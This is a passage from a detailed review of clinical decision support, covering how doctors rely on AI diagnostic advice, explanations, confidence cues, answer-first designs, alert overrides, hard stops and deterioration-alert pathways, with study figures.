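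Lopez and colleagues added a sentence to the input in which the clinician said they were not confident. This restored the lost accuracy in the three models they tested, and the models still benefited from a clinician's list when it was right. But it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

For models that conform easily to the clinician's opinion, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's opinion before entering the clinician's. Software could do this in the background and hide the result until the doctor has answered, so that neither opinion influences the other. Everett's trial did not test this arrangement. Keeping the opinions independent would also be harder on a ward than with written cases, because the admission note that the AI reads usually already contains someone's diagnosis.

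### Explanations that persuade

Explanations are meant to let clinicians check an AI's reasons against what they know about the patient. Early trials often used heat maps, which colour the parts of a scan that most influenced the AI. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such explanations could protect clinicians from a biased AI. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital clinicians judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure; 226 clinicians were given explanations and 231 were not. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

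Adding heat maps to accurate AI predictions has not improved clinicians' accuracy much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. A heat map shows where the AI found its evidence but not why that evidence favours one disease over another. For instance, highlighting the lower part of a lung doesn't help a doctor decide between pneumonia and fluid from heart failure.

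Language models can explain their advice in writing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan.

| Advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
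|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation, so the reasoning itself does not seem to have exposed many mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors, and it may have done so compared with the list of five.

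The step-by-step format's advantage came partly from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when asked to reason step by step. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the AI was correct. It disappeared when they kept only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this also removed many of the cases where the format could make a difference.

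*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern from another experiment. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 70% to 75%, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (38%) as without them (40%). The explanations made the advice more persuasive without helping people recognise when it was wrong. Average accuracy can still rise if the AI is usually right.

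Doctors sometimes abandon right answers even after checking an AI's citations, though citations might seem safer than explanations because doctors can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then read an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

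In 48 of the decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Citations helped when the AI was right and the doctor was wrong, raising the share who switched to the right answer from 34% to 77%.

Trusting a supported answer was reasonable on average, because the AI was right on 93% of questions where most doctors thought a source supported it and on 66% of the others. However, Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. Some doctors may have been persuaded by the answer before they read the source generously, in which case the citation did not cause them to switch. A source can also support a general statement about a disease but be irrelevant to the patient,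 and a quick check of the citation would not reveal this.

Explanations seem to matter less than the quality of the AI's advice. The scoping review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that the AI's correctness and clinicians' existing attitudes to AI had more consistent effects than explanations did.

### Prompts for reasoning about a treatment

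Explanations assume that the clinician's main task is to accept or reject the AI's answer. In a complex treatment decision, the clinician may need help with an earlier step, such as noticing a finding that doesn't fit. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, call the separate pieces of information on an AI display reasoning cues, and studied which thoughts each one prompts. They observed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for four complex sepsis patients, three with AI and one without. The AI found similar past patients and used their records to produce eight kinds of cue, including these four:

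| Cue | Mental step | Example from the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| A possible treatment | Consider an alternative | Twelve of 19 doctors who saw a mention of diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, considered giving them. One of six without AI did. |
| An unusual feature of the patient | Resolve a contradiction | Four of five doctors looked into an old heart-valve problem and decided it was no longer a reason to limit fluids. |
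| How often other clinicians chose a plan | Second-guess the plan | A doctor learned that almost nobody had chosen her plan, and looked for another way to avoid fluid overload. |
| No difference in risk between plans | Accept that several plans are reasonable | Some doctors felt reassured and followed their usual practice. |

A cue showing how the patient resembled others had no visible effect. Several doctors wanted to see the unusual features only after they had formed their own impression. The sessions show that cues can change a doctor's reasoning, but nobody measured whether the resulting decisions were better. For example, nine of the 12 doctors who considered diuretics chose them, but the study cannot show whether that was the right choice.

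Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, measured decision quality in a randomised experiment with 228 American critical-care physicians. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment for each of the experiment's six cases. The physicians saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The researchers expected that both kinds of list would leave physicians more room for their own judgement, and that warnings about options to avoid would make them reconsider a risky plan.

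Physicians chose one of the treatments the panel rated best in 56.3% of decisions when the AI gave a single recommendation, 47.9% when it listed options to consider, 42.9% when it listed options to avoid, and 47.1% without AI. The single recommendation was significantly better than the options to avoid, but no format was significantly better than no AI.

The single recommendation did best even though it was often poor. Always following it would have produced a best-rated choice in only 31.8% of decisions. Some physicians accepted it, about as readily when it was poor as when it was good. Others adapted it, for example by keeping the recommended fluids but changing the plan for vasopressors. When the advice was poor, plans close to it were much more likely to be among the best-rated than plans that differed more.

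This is the first good evidence that taking only part of an AI's advice can improve a treatment decision. But the result depends on where the best treatment lay in these six cases, because a small change to a poor recommendation helps only if a good plan is close to it. The improvement was also measured by expert ratings rather than patient outcomes.

The options to consider also confused some physicians, one of whom was frustrated "to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Together with Spitzer's results, this suggests that a list is a poor way to advise someone who has to choose one answer. Lists may work better earlier in diagnosis. Doctors did well with Everett's AI, which also listed five diagnoses, but their task included naming three possibilities.

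### A traffic light from three models

A confidence cue is meant to show clinicians which advice to check most closely. Qazi and colleagues tested such a cue after finding that errors in ChatGPT's advice lowered doctors' scores. In their second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

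According to the registration for the *Behavioral Nudges* trial, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and these ratings set the color of the light. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three ratings were 100%, and orange otherwise. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and produce a red light.

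Physicians given the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain for a small change to the screen, though the true effect could be slight or large. The physicians received the accuracy statement and the light together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The score averages all six cases, so the gain could include better use of correct advice as well as more errors caught. Half the recommendations were wrong, which gave a warning far more chances to help than it would have with a system that is wrong one time in ten.

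The light can fail when all three models share an error. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, so the models were rating mistakes they had not made. GPT-5.1 wrote the advice and was also one of the three raters. If it makes a mistake of its own, it may fail to detect that mistake when it rates the answer. The other two models may miss it too, because they probably learned from much of the same text. The light would then be orange or even green for a wrong diagnosis.

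Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases. A doctor who checks every answer catches half the errors and misses five. With the light, she checks only the red answers and catches every error among them, so she misses only the errors that all three models share. The light helps her if the models share three of the ten errors, but she would do better without it if they share seven. In this simple case, the light helps only if the models share a smaller proportion of the AI's errors than the doctor would miss on her own.

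Nobody has measured that proportion on a ward, but the anchoring experiments give reason to worry. If a specialist has written a wrong diagnosis in the notes, all three models will receive it. *ROUNDS* found that a clinician's wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy in every model it tested. A hospital could reduce this risk by removing earlier diagnoses from the text given to the rating models. It should also test the light on real mistakes the AI has made, and count how often all three models miss them.

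Confidence signals can still be useful. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, lists them among the features that influenced whether clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. It also links over-reliance in some studies to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring. A high-confidence cue, such as a green light, could also lead to over-reliance when a clinician sees it at the end of a long shift.

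### Requiring an answer first

Software can withhold the AI's advice until the clinician has entered her own answer. Committing to an answer first is meant to make her notice any disagreement with the AI and decide which answer is better. Everett and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which features that forced people to think for themselves reduced over-reliance on AI. The participants were not clinicians, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

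The clinical results are less encouraging. Everett's AI-second group answered before seeing the AI's analysis, but did no better overall than doctors who saw it straight away. Chanda's doctors also answered first, yet they gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI disagreed and was wrong. Neither study compared the effects of wrong advice given before and after doctors answered independently, so answering first may still offer some protection, but clearly not enough to make an unreliable AI safe.

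Answering first also takes time. In Everett's trial, doctors spent an average of 688 seconds on each case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the times were 723 and 631 seconds. An extra 92 seconds per case would add about half an hour to a round of 20 patients if a doctor used the tool for each one.

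All six of those participants were among the 43 doctors in the AI-second group, who had to answer first. Some pasted in the case without their own answer. The session was paid and had a facilitator available, so more doctors would probably skip the step on a busy night. As with a soft stop, doctors can easily get past a compulsory answer box by typing something meaningless. However, they did not seem to dislike the tool, since 95% of the AI-second group said they would use it in their daily work.

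Late advice may also be less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. This would fit Everett's trial, where the AI-first group scored better on diagnosis and next steps. The best order may therefore depend on whether the doctor is more likely to miss a disease or to be misled by a wrong suggestion.

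Requiring clinicians to record their own view before seeing the software's is least burdensome where they already write it down. A doctor admitting a patient records a likely diagnosis and a plan, and software could wait for that note before showing its opinion. The hospital would also get a record of what the doctor thought beforehand, which it needs to measure how the advice changed decisions. The same requirement would not work for a deterioration alert, because the alert has to reach a nurse or doctor who may not be thinking about that patient.

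## Overrides: how clinicians refuse an alert and what refusals show

Clinicians override most drug-interaction alerts. Refusing an alert can be good care, depending on the patient, though hospitals often treat these overrides as a fault to correct. How easily a clinician can refuse depends on the software. An override concerns one alert about one patient, unlike a hospital's decision to switch off a whole AI tool.

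### From held order to repeat alert

Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who takes warfarin. Taking both drugs makes bleeding much more likely. The software can hold the order or let it through with a warning. It then offers choices, such as cancelling the antibiotic, changing it or continuing. If the doctor continues, the software may require a reason and notify a pharmacist. It may also show the same warning to the next doctor who renews the order.

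*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (Rehr et al., 2018) describes how doctors overrode medication alerts in six American intensive care units. A doctor could override an alert without explanation or choose from up to six listed reasons, such as "Patient tolerated before", but could not add a comment to a listed reason.

Overriding an alert there did not correct the record that had caused it. Doctors labelled 48 allergy alerts "Inaccurate warning", and reviewers agreed that 40 of those overrides were appropriate. Yet doctors corrected only one of the 48 entries during the patient's stay in intensive care, so the others could keep triggering the same alert. The hospital's previous software had let doctors delete a wrong allergy entry while overriding the alert.

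The four main designs differ in what a clinician has to do to proceed.

| Design | What the clinician must do to proceed | What the hospital can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent dismissal | Close the alert or work past it | That the order went ahead | The clinician may not have read the alert |
| Soft stop | Acknowledge the alert or give a reason | The stated reason | A meaningless click is enough |
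| Hard stop with no release | Change the order | What the clinician ordered instead | Patients who need the original order cannot get it |
| Second-person authorisation | Get a pharmacist or senior colleague to agree | Who agreed, and why | The patient waits until that person answers |

Researchers usually count authorisation by a second person as a hard stop. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, for example, includes among hard stops those that a clinician can release by consulting an expert. A soft stop requires much less of the clinician. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, designed one for clinicians who ordered warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. The commercial software displayed only a passive warning for this combination.

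### The warfarin trial

The same team also ran the best-known trial of a hard stop, at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. It tested a new alert that blocked orders combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The usual practice there was for a pharmacist to telephone any clinician who prescribed the two drugs together (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*). The team randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident doctors, to either the alert or the usual practice.

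The alert prohibited the combination unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could override it by calling the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. They entered that reason only seven times. The team called the design a "nearly hard stop". Penn Medicine, the university's health system, describes this as a block that clinicians can release only by a deliberately inconvenient method.

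The trial measured how often clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions when a clinician in the control group would have received one. Strom and Schinnar report that clinicians with the alert were 88% less likely to reorder, which must refer to adjusted odds. Reordering was about half as common with the alert (43%) as without it (86.5%). The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

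The ten-minute limit probably favoured the alert, which appeared immediately, whereas a pharmacist might telephone half an hour later, too late for any change to count. A clinician who got the antibiotic by calling the pharmacy may also have counted as a success, because the call bypassed the ordering system. The hard stop clearly changed what clinicians entered in the computer, but its effect on which drugs patients received is less clear.

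Each month, the team looked for patients whose treatment the alert had disrupted, and found four in total. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one and three days for warfarin. The team found no infection or clot that these disruptions could have caused, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six of the planned seven months. The board had originally questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group an alert that seemed bound to work.

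The alerts in the hard-stop group concerned only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a delay. The wording may have contributed to the warfarin delays. It included an instruction for clinicians ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first, but none for patients who needed both drugs.

Nobody knows whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that finding out would require reviewing the patients who received both drugs to see how many had bled. The ethics board could count the delays but not the bleeds the alert had prevented. After the trial, the hospitals relied on the pharmacist's call, and about 300 patients a year still received both drugs. According to Penn Medicine, the combination was sometimes the right treatment, for instance in patients with HIV.

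### When to block an order

Later evidence suggests that hard stops change behaviour more than soft stops do. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a Yale University review of 32 articles. Hard stops did better in three of the four studies that compared the two designs directly. The fourth, on renewing orders for physical restraints, found no difference. None of the four compared adverse events, so the review cannot show which design is safer.

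Clinicians also find ways around hard stops. Three of the ten studies that reported on users' experience found poor acceptance. In one, clinicians avoided a note template because it made them record the purpose of chemotherapy. In another, the researchers suspected that clinicians were entering false data to keep a value below the level that triggered the stop. A hard stop can therefore damage the record that other alerts depend on.

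Even an alert that changes prescribing as intended can cause harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. But in one study, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery.

Whether to use a hard stop depends on how often it would block an order the patient really needs. Let v be the share of blocked orders that are valid exceptions of this kind, and g the extra share of unsafe orders that a hard stop prevents compared with a milder alternative. If H is the average harm from an unsafe order and D the average harm from delaying a valid one, the hard stop does more good than harm when:

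(1 − v) × g × H > v × D

Suppose a drug combination causes a serious bleed in one patient in 50, delaying a needed drug seriously harms one patient in 100, and g is the 44-point difference from the warfarin trial. If 300 of 1,000 blocked orders are valid exceptions, the hard stop prevents about 306 of the 700 unsafe orders, avoiding about six bleeds, while the delays seriously harm three patients. If 600 are valid, it avoids three or four bleeds and the delays seriously harm six patients. The number of bleeds avoided equals the number of patients seriously harmed by delays when about 47% of the blocked orders are valid.

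A hard stop is easiest to justify when there are no valid exceptions. Injecting the cancer drug vincristine into the spinal fluid is usually fatal and never correct, so software should block it. But if a hospital used a sepsis score to block orders and the score was correct for only one patient in five, v would be about 80%. With the same g, the harm from an unsafe order would have to be about nine times the harm from a delay to justify the block.

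The harm from delay depends heavily on staffing. If a pharmacist answers within two minutes, D is close to zero, but if nobody answers until morning, the same stop could make a patient miss several doses. A hospital that wants second-person authorisation at night needs someone available to give it. It should also keep measuring g, since the effect of the warfarin alert declined within months.

### What a high override rate can hide

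Two meta-analyses have estimated how often clinicians override drug-interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an override rate of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) found a rate of 80% (73% to 87%), with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. In the first analysis, nearly all the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so its average poorly predicts the rate at any one hospital.

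A high override rate doesn't show that clinicians are making mistakes. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts need action. Clinicians who read every alert and judge it perfectly would override 90 of them, as would clinicians who read none and accept one in ten at random.

| | Clinicians who judge every alert correctly | Clinicians who read none |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
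| Alerts needing action that they accept | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Overrides that are appropriate | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |

The override rate is 90% in both groups. The share of overrides that are appropriate also looks good, at 90%, even for clinicians who read none of the alerts, because most of the alerts did not matter. The groups differ in how many of the ten important alerts they accept. To measure that, researchers have to review accepted alerts as well as overridden ones.

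In one extreme case, software at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston warned doctors about drugs that might be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function. EHRIntelligence, a health-technology news site, reports that doctors overrode all 37,100 alerts suggesting a different dose and all 5,095 advising against a drug. Reviewers judged that 90.5% of the dose overrides and 76.5% of the others were appropriate. Because doctors overrode every alert, these figures measure the quality of the alerts, not doctors' ability to pick out the useful ones. If the percentages apply to all the alerts, about 4,700 overrides were inappropriate. The researchers identified five adverse drug events, four of them linked to inappropriate overrides.

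It is also unclear how much harm patients suffer when clinicians override drug interaction alerts. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight suitable studies, covering 43,413 patients. The alerts had a modest effect on prescribing but did not significantly reduce harm from the interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). The interval is wide enough to include a large benefit, but a hospital cannot assume that halving its override rate would prevent much harm.

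### Expert judgements by type of alert

Reviewers usually judge whether an override was appropriate by reading the patient's chart and applying criteria they set beforehand. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) collected 23 studies of overrides, many of which included such reviews. Becker's Hospital Review describes one from a 793-bed teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode 73% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate. The table combines results from these sources with those from the Brigham kidney alerts.

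| Type of alert | Lowest share of overrides judged appropriate | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83% | 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% |
| Dose | 44% | 89% |
| Drug interaction | 0% | 84% |
| Patient's age | 14% | 57% |
| Kidney function | 2% | 91% |

Clinicians are usually right to override allergy and duplicate-drug alerts, so these are good candidates for removal or better targeting. Age alerts, however, deserve more attention than they get. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* likewise concludes that whether an override is appropriate depends largely on the type of alert.

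The range for kidney alerts is so wide that we can infer almost nothing from the category alone. The hospitals used different software, and their reviewers applied different criteria. Rehr and colleagues also found that an alert may account for a patient's poor kidney function but not for the dialysis that compensates for it, so a doctor who overrides the alert may be giving the right dose.

The 0% for interactions is much less damning than it looks. It comes from 15 overrides in Rehr's intensive care study, all of which doctors had labelled "Inaccurate warning". The reviewers judged an override inappropriate if the interaction put the patient at risk of harm, however rare that harm was. By that standard, overriding an alert about a real interaction is almost always inappropriate, even if the patient needs both drugs. Most of the 15 overrides concerned drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm,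 in units where staff monitor patients closely. The next-lowest figure in Poly's table is 12%. Poly's abstract gives a maximum of 95%, but the highest figure the paper lists for a single study is 84%.

Reviewers in these studies generally agreed with one another, but two reviewers applying the same strict rule can agree and both be too strict. Harm to patients is a better test of their judgements. Only five of Poly's 23 studies examined it, and all five reported more adverse drug events with inappropriate overrides. This suggests that the reviewers' judgements have some value, even if their percentages are rough.

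### What the recorded reasons mean

Reason codes could make it easier to separate good overrides from bad ones, because the software collects them automatically. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined a year of records from a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Doctors overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction alerts, or 92%.

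| Recorded reason | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 2,168 | 33% |
| Will adjust the dose as recommended | 1,781 | 27% |
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | 1,690 | 26% |
| No reason selected | 854 | 13% |
| Other, in free text | 45 | Under 1% |
| No reasonable alternative | 13 | Under 1% |

Doctors who chose either of the two most common override reasons were promising to follow the alert's advice. If they kept all those promises, doctors really refused only 2,602 of the 7,098 alerts, which is 37% rather than 92%. If they kept none, they were just choosing a reason to get past the alert quickly. Alanazi and colleagues did not check what doctors did next, but a hospital could do so by looking for a changed dose or a blood test in the following days. Better still, choosing "will monitor" could open an order for the test.

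Other overrides have no useful explanation. Grizzle, Mahmood and Ko (2007) found in *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* that 53% of prescribers gave no clinical justification. Alanazi and colleagues attribute their lower figure of 13% to compulsory reporting. But requiring a reason can also produce false ones, since the quickest way to comply is to click the first item on the list. Doctors in the Alabama study of allergy alerts reportedly accepted the default reason. Free text can be just as uninformative, since the software may accept a full stop or "ok".

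Even an honestly chosen override code leaves out context. "Patient tolerated before" doesn't show whether the patient took the drug combination for two days or ten years, or whether the doses were the same. A junior doctor carrying out a consultant's decision may have no accurate option to choose. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that common reasons such as "Will monitor" provide little insight into alert fatigue, because careful and tired doctors can both choose them.

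A rarely used override reason may be more informative. In Rehr's study of intensive care units, clinicians chose "Inaccurate warning" for only 268 of 26,501 overrides, and only 22 of the 493 clinicians ever used it. Those who used it most also used other reasons, which suggests they chose it deliberately. Reviewers examined 93 of the "Inaccurate warning" overrides and found 66% appropriate.

Some overrides revealed mistakes that a hospital could fix. One patient's heparin allergy triggered an alert about potassium in saline because the allergy entry included the saline the heparin was dissolved in. Another patient's seafood allergy was recorded as an iodine allergy, which triggered an alert about the heart drug amiodarone. But the code doctors chose for these overrides would miss most faulty alerts because so few doctors use it. It also did not help find useless interaction alerts.

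### Training AI on overrides

In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose using overrides to train the AI that makes the recommendations. Developers already train language models on people's choices between two answers. A doctor who rejects a recommended treatment and orders another makes a similar choice, and the patient's record may later show how it turned out. Changing a recommendation provides even more information. For example, halving the dose suggests that the drug was right but the amount was too high.

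The proposal, from a company called Altitude, concerns the long-term care of conditions such as heart failure. The company has not yet published tests of its predictions. Singh and colleagues divide overrides into five types, each calling for a different response.

| Type of override | Why the clinician refuses | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something that is not in the record | Add the missing information |
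| Judgement | The clinician has the same information and disagrees | Change the recommendation |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks time, staff or tools | Leave the override out of training |
| Protocol | A local rule takes priority | Add the rule to the model |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act | Support the clinician and keep the recommendation |

The last type matters because a model could otherwise learn to stop giving good advice. Suppose an AI recommends a heart-failure drug to 50 clinicians. The 15 experienced ones accept, but the other 35 refuse because they have never started a patient on it. A simple model would learn from the majority that the recommendation was wrong. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias and propose giving more weight to clinicians with greater estimated skill. If an experienced clinician's response counts four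 times as much as an inexperienced one's, the acceptances outweigh the refusals by 60 to 35, but if it counts only twice as much, the refusals still outweigh the acceptances by 35 to 30. The remedy works only if the weights are large enough, and nobody has shown that developers could estimate them reliably.

Overrides made in haste are hard to filter out. The workflow type is meant to set them apart, but clinicians do not label their overrides, so software has to infer the type from patterns of behaviour. A doctor who overrides an alert because the next patient is waiting may leave the same record as one who disagrees with it.

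None of the five types covers overrides made out of habit, because a doctor who closes a recommendation unread has not disagreed with it. Such overrides could be common, since Singh and colleagues expect each clinician to respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week, or one every four to six minutes of a 40-hour week. They treat this volume as an advantage because it yields more training data, but it could also cause alert fatigue, which makes the data unreliable.

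A related weakness is that the method for estimating skill rates clinicians as more capable when the current model predicts their responses well. This favours a clinician who accepts nearly everything over an expert who notices what the model has missed, because the expert is harder to predict. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the trained model against patients' outcomes. But doctors may refer sicker patients to specialists, so those patients could do worse even when the referral was right. Singh and colleagues name statistical methods for separating the effect of the referral from that of the illness, but do not develop them.

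Local incentives may be the most serious problem. Where doctors earn more by referring patients, a model could learn that referral is the best treatment. The proposed model includes the payment contract in its definition of the best action, so it could recommend different care for two patients who differ only in their insurer. Singh and colleagues want to train it where payment rewards good outcomes, but they acknowledge that such organisations can have biases too. In their example, clinicians have learned to refer too few patients to heart specialists. The model stops suggesting referrals and, as with a filter that hides alerts, the mistake cannot be detected from the override data. Giving more weight to the most experienced clinicians makes the problem worse if they share the habit.

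They suggest occasionally showing recommendations that the model has stopped making and comparing its advice with guidelines. Both seem necessary for any system that learns from overrides. But the method would be harder to use for the hospital alerts in this section, which Singh and colleagues describe as one-off events with little context and no follow-up. For now, a hospital would do better to have a pharmacist investigate clusters of overrides, as Rehr's reviewers did, than to let a model treat each override as a correction.

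### What nurses say they would do

Most override research concerns doctors who prescribe drugs. Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026), in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025. The hospital was gradually introducing AI that scored patients' risk of deterioration, reordered task lists and suggested text for notes. Nurses read eight scenarios and rated how likely they were to override, dismiss or modify the AI's advice. Each nurse's ratings added up to a total score between 8 and 40.

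Nurses with low alert fatigue had an average total score of 9.4 for intention to override, compared with 18.9 for those with high alert fatigue. After adjustment for other factors, a five-point increase on the 12-to-60 fatigue scale was associated with a 1.6-point increase in intention to override. Nurses who reported more moral distress, the strain of feeling unable to do what they believe is right, had stronger intentions to override. Those who felt safe to speak up in their teams had weaker intentions. The factors in the analysis explained about a third of the variation in intention to override.

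These are stated intentions, and Clej and colleagues had no records of what the nurses did when real alerts appeared. Only 47 of the nurses had received formal training on any of the tools, so some answers may reflect general attitudes to AI. Part of the link with alert fatigue may come from overlapping questions. On the fatigue questionnaire, nurses reported whether they dismissed alerts without fully reading them, which is close to reporting whether they would override one.

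A high total doesn't mean poor judgement either. In one scenario, a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk, and a nurse who has just examined that patient could have good reason to dismiss the flag. Clej and colleagues also describe 27% of the nurses as "over-trusting", but they grouped the nurses by measures such as workload, distress and sleep, and chose the name afterwards. The nurses in this group were the least strained in the survey, and nobody tested whether they would accept wrong advice.

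## Who responds to an alert and what care follows

An alert about a deteriorating patient helps only if someone goes to the bedside and does something useful. Hospitals arrange this through a care pathway, the agreed sequence of who assesses, decides and acts for a given clinical problem. A deterioration alert usually takes one of three routes. An off-site nurse can screen it and call the hospital, the nurses and doctors already looking after the patient can see it themselves, or the software can directly notify a rapid response team, a group of critical-care staff who assess deteriorating patients outside intensive care.

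### Three ways to reach the 03:10 patient

In the earlier example, a surgical patient's risk score crosses the threshold at 03:10. Under Kaiser Permanente's system in northern California, the alert would go to a remote nurse, who reads the patient's record and telephones the hospital's rapid response nurse. That nurse examines the patient and calls the doctor. The doctor can start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation. The remote nurse keeps following the patient and checks that the hospital completes each step.

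At RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, the software would text the rapid response team the main reason for the alert. On a ward using CONCERN, a score based on nurses' record-keeping, an icon beside the patient's name would turn red, but someone would have to open the patient list to see it.

| | Remote nurse | Direct to response team | Bedside team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoffs before someone examines the patient | Software to remote nurse, then to response nurse | Software to response team | Software to whoever opens the patient list |
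| Time limit | No immediate response required, since the warning covers 12 hours | The message goes out at once | None |
| Extra work | One new alert a day for every 35 patients | Team called in 12 more of every 100 high-risk stays | A glance at the list, then any extra checks |
| Where the alert can get lost | The record looks reassuring, or the response nurse is with someone else | The team is at a cardiac arrest, or a rule has silenced the message | Nobody looks, or nurse and doctor each assume the other is acting |

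A hospital with 300 ward patients would get about nine alerts a day at Kaiser's rate. CONCERN's designers aimed to show 2% to 3% of ward patients as red and 20% to 25% as yellow, so a nurse with six patients would usually have one or two yellow icons and rarely see a red one.

The direct route has the fewest steps, but it can fail without anyone noticing. According to Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, the software sends no message if the patient has had a rapid response call or a sepsis alert in the past six hours. If a doctor had dismissed a sepsis alert about this patient at 22:00, the team would get no message at 03:10. In Kaiser's longer route, the remote nurse can call again if she notices that nobody has come. A hospital using either of the other routes needs another way to catch a missed response, such as a second message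 to a senior nurse if no one has recorded an examination within half an hour.

### Remote screening at Kaiser Permanente

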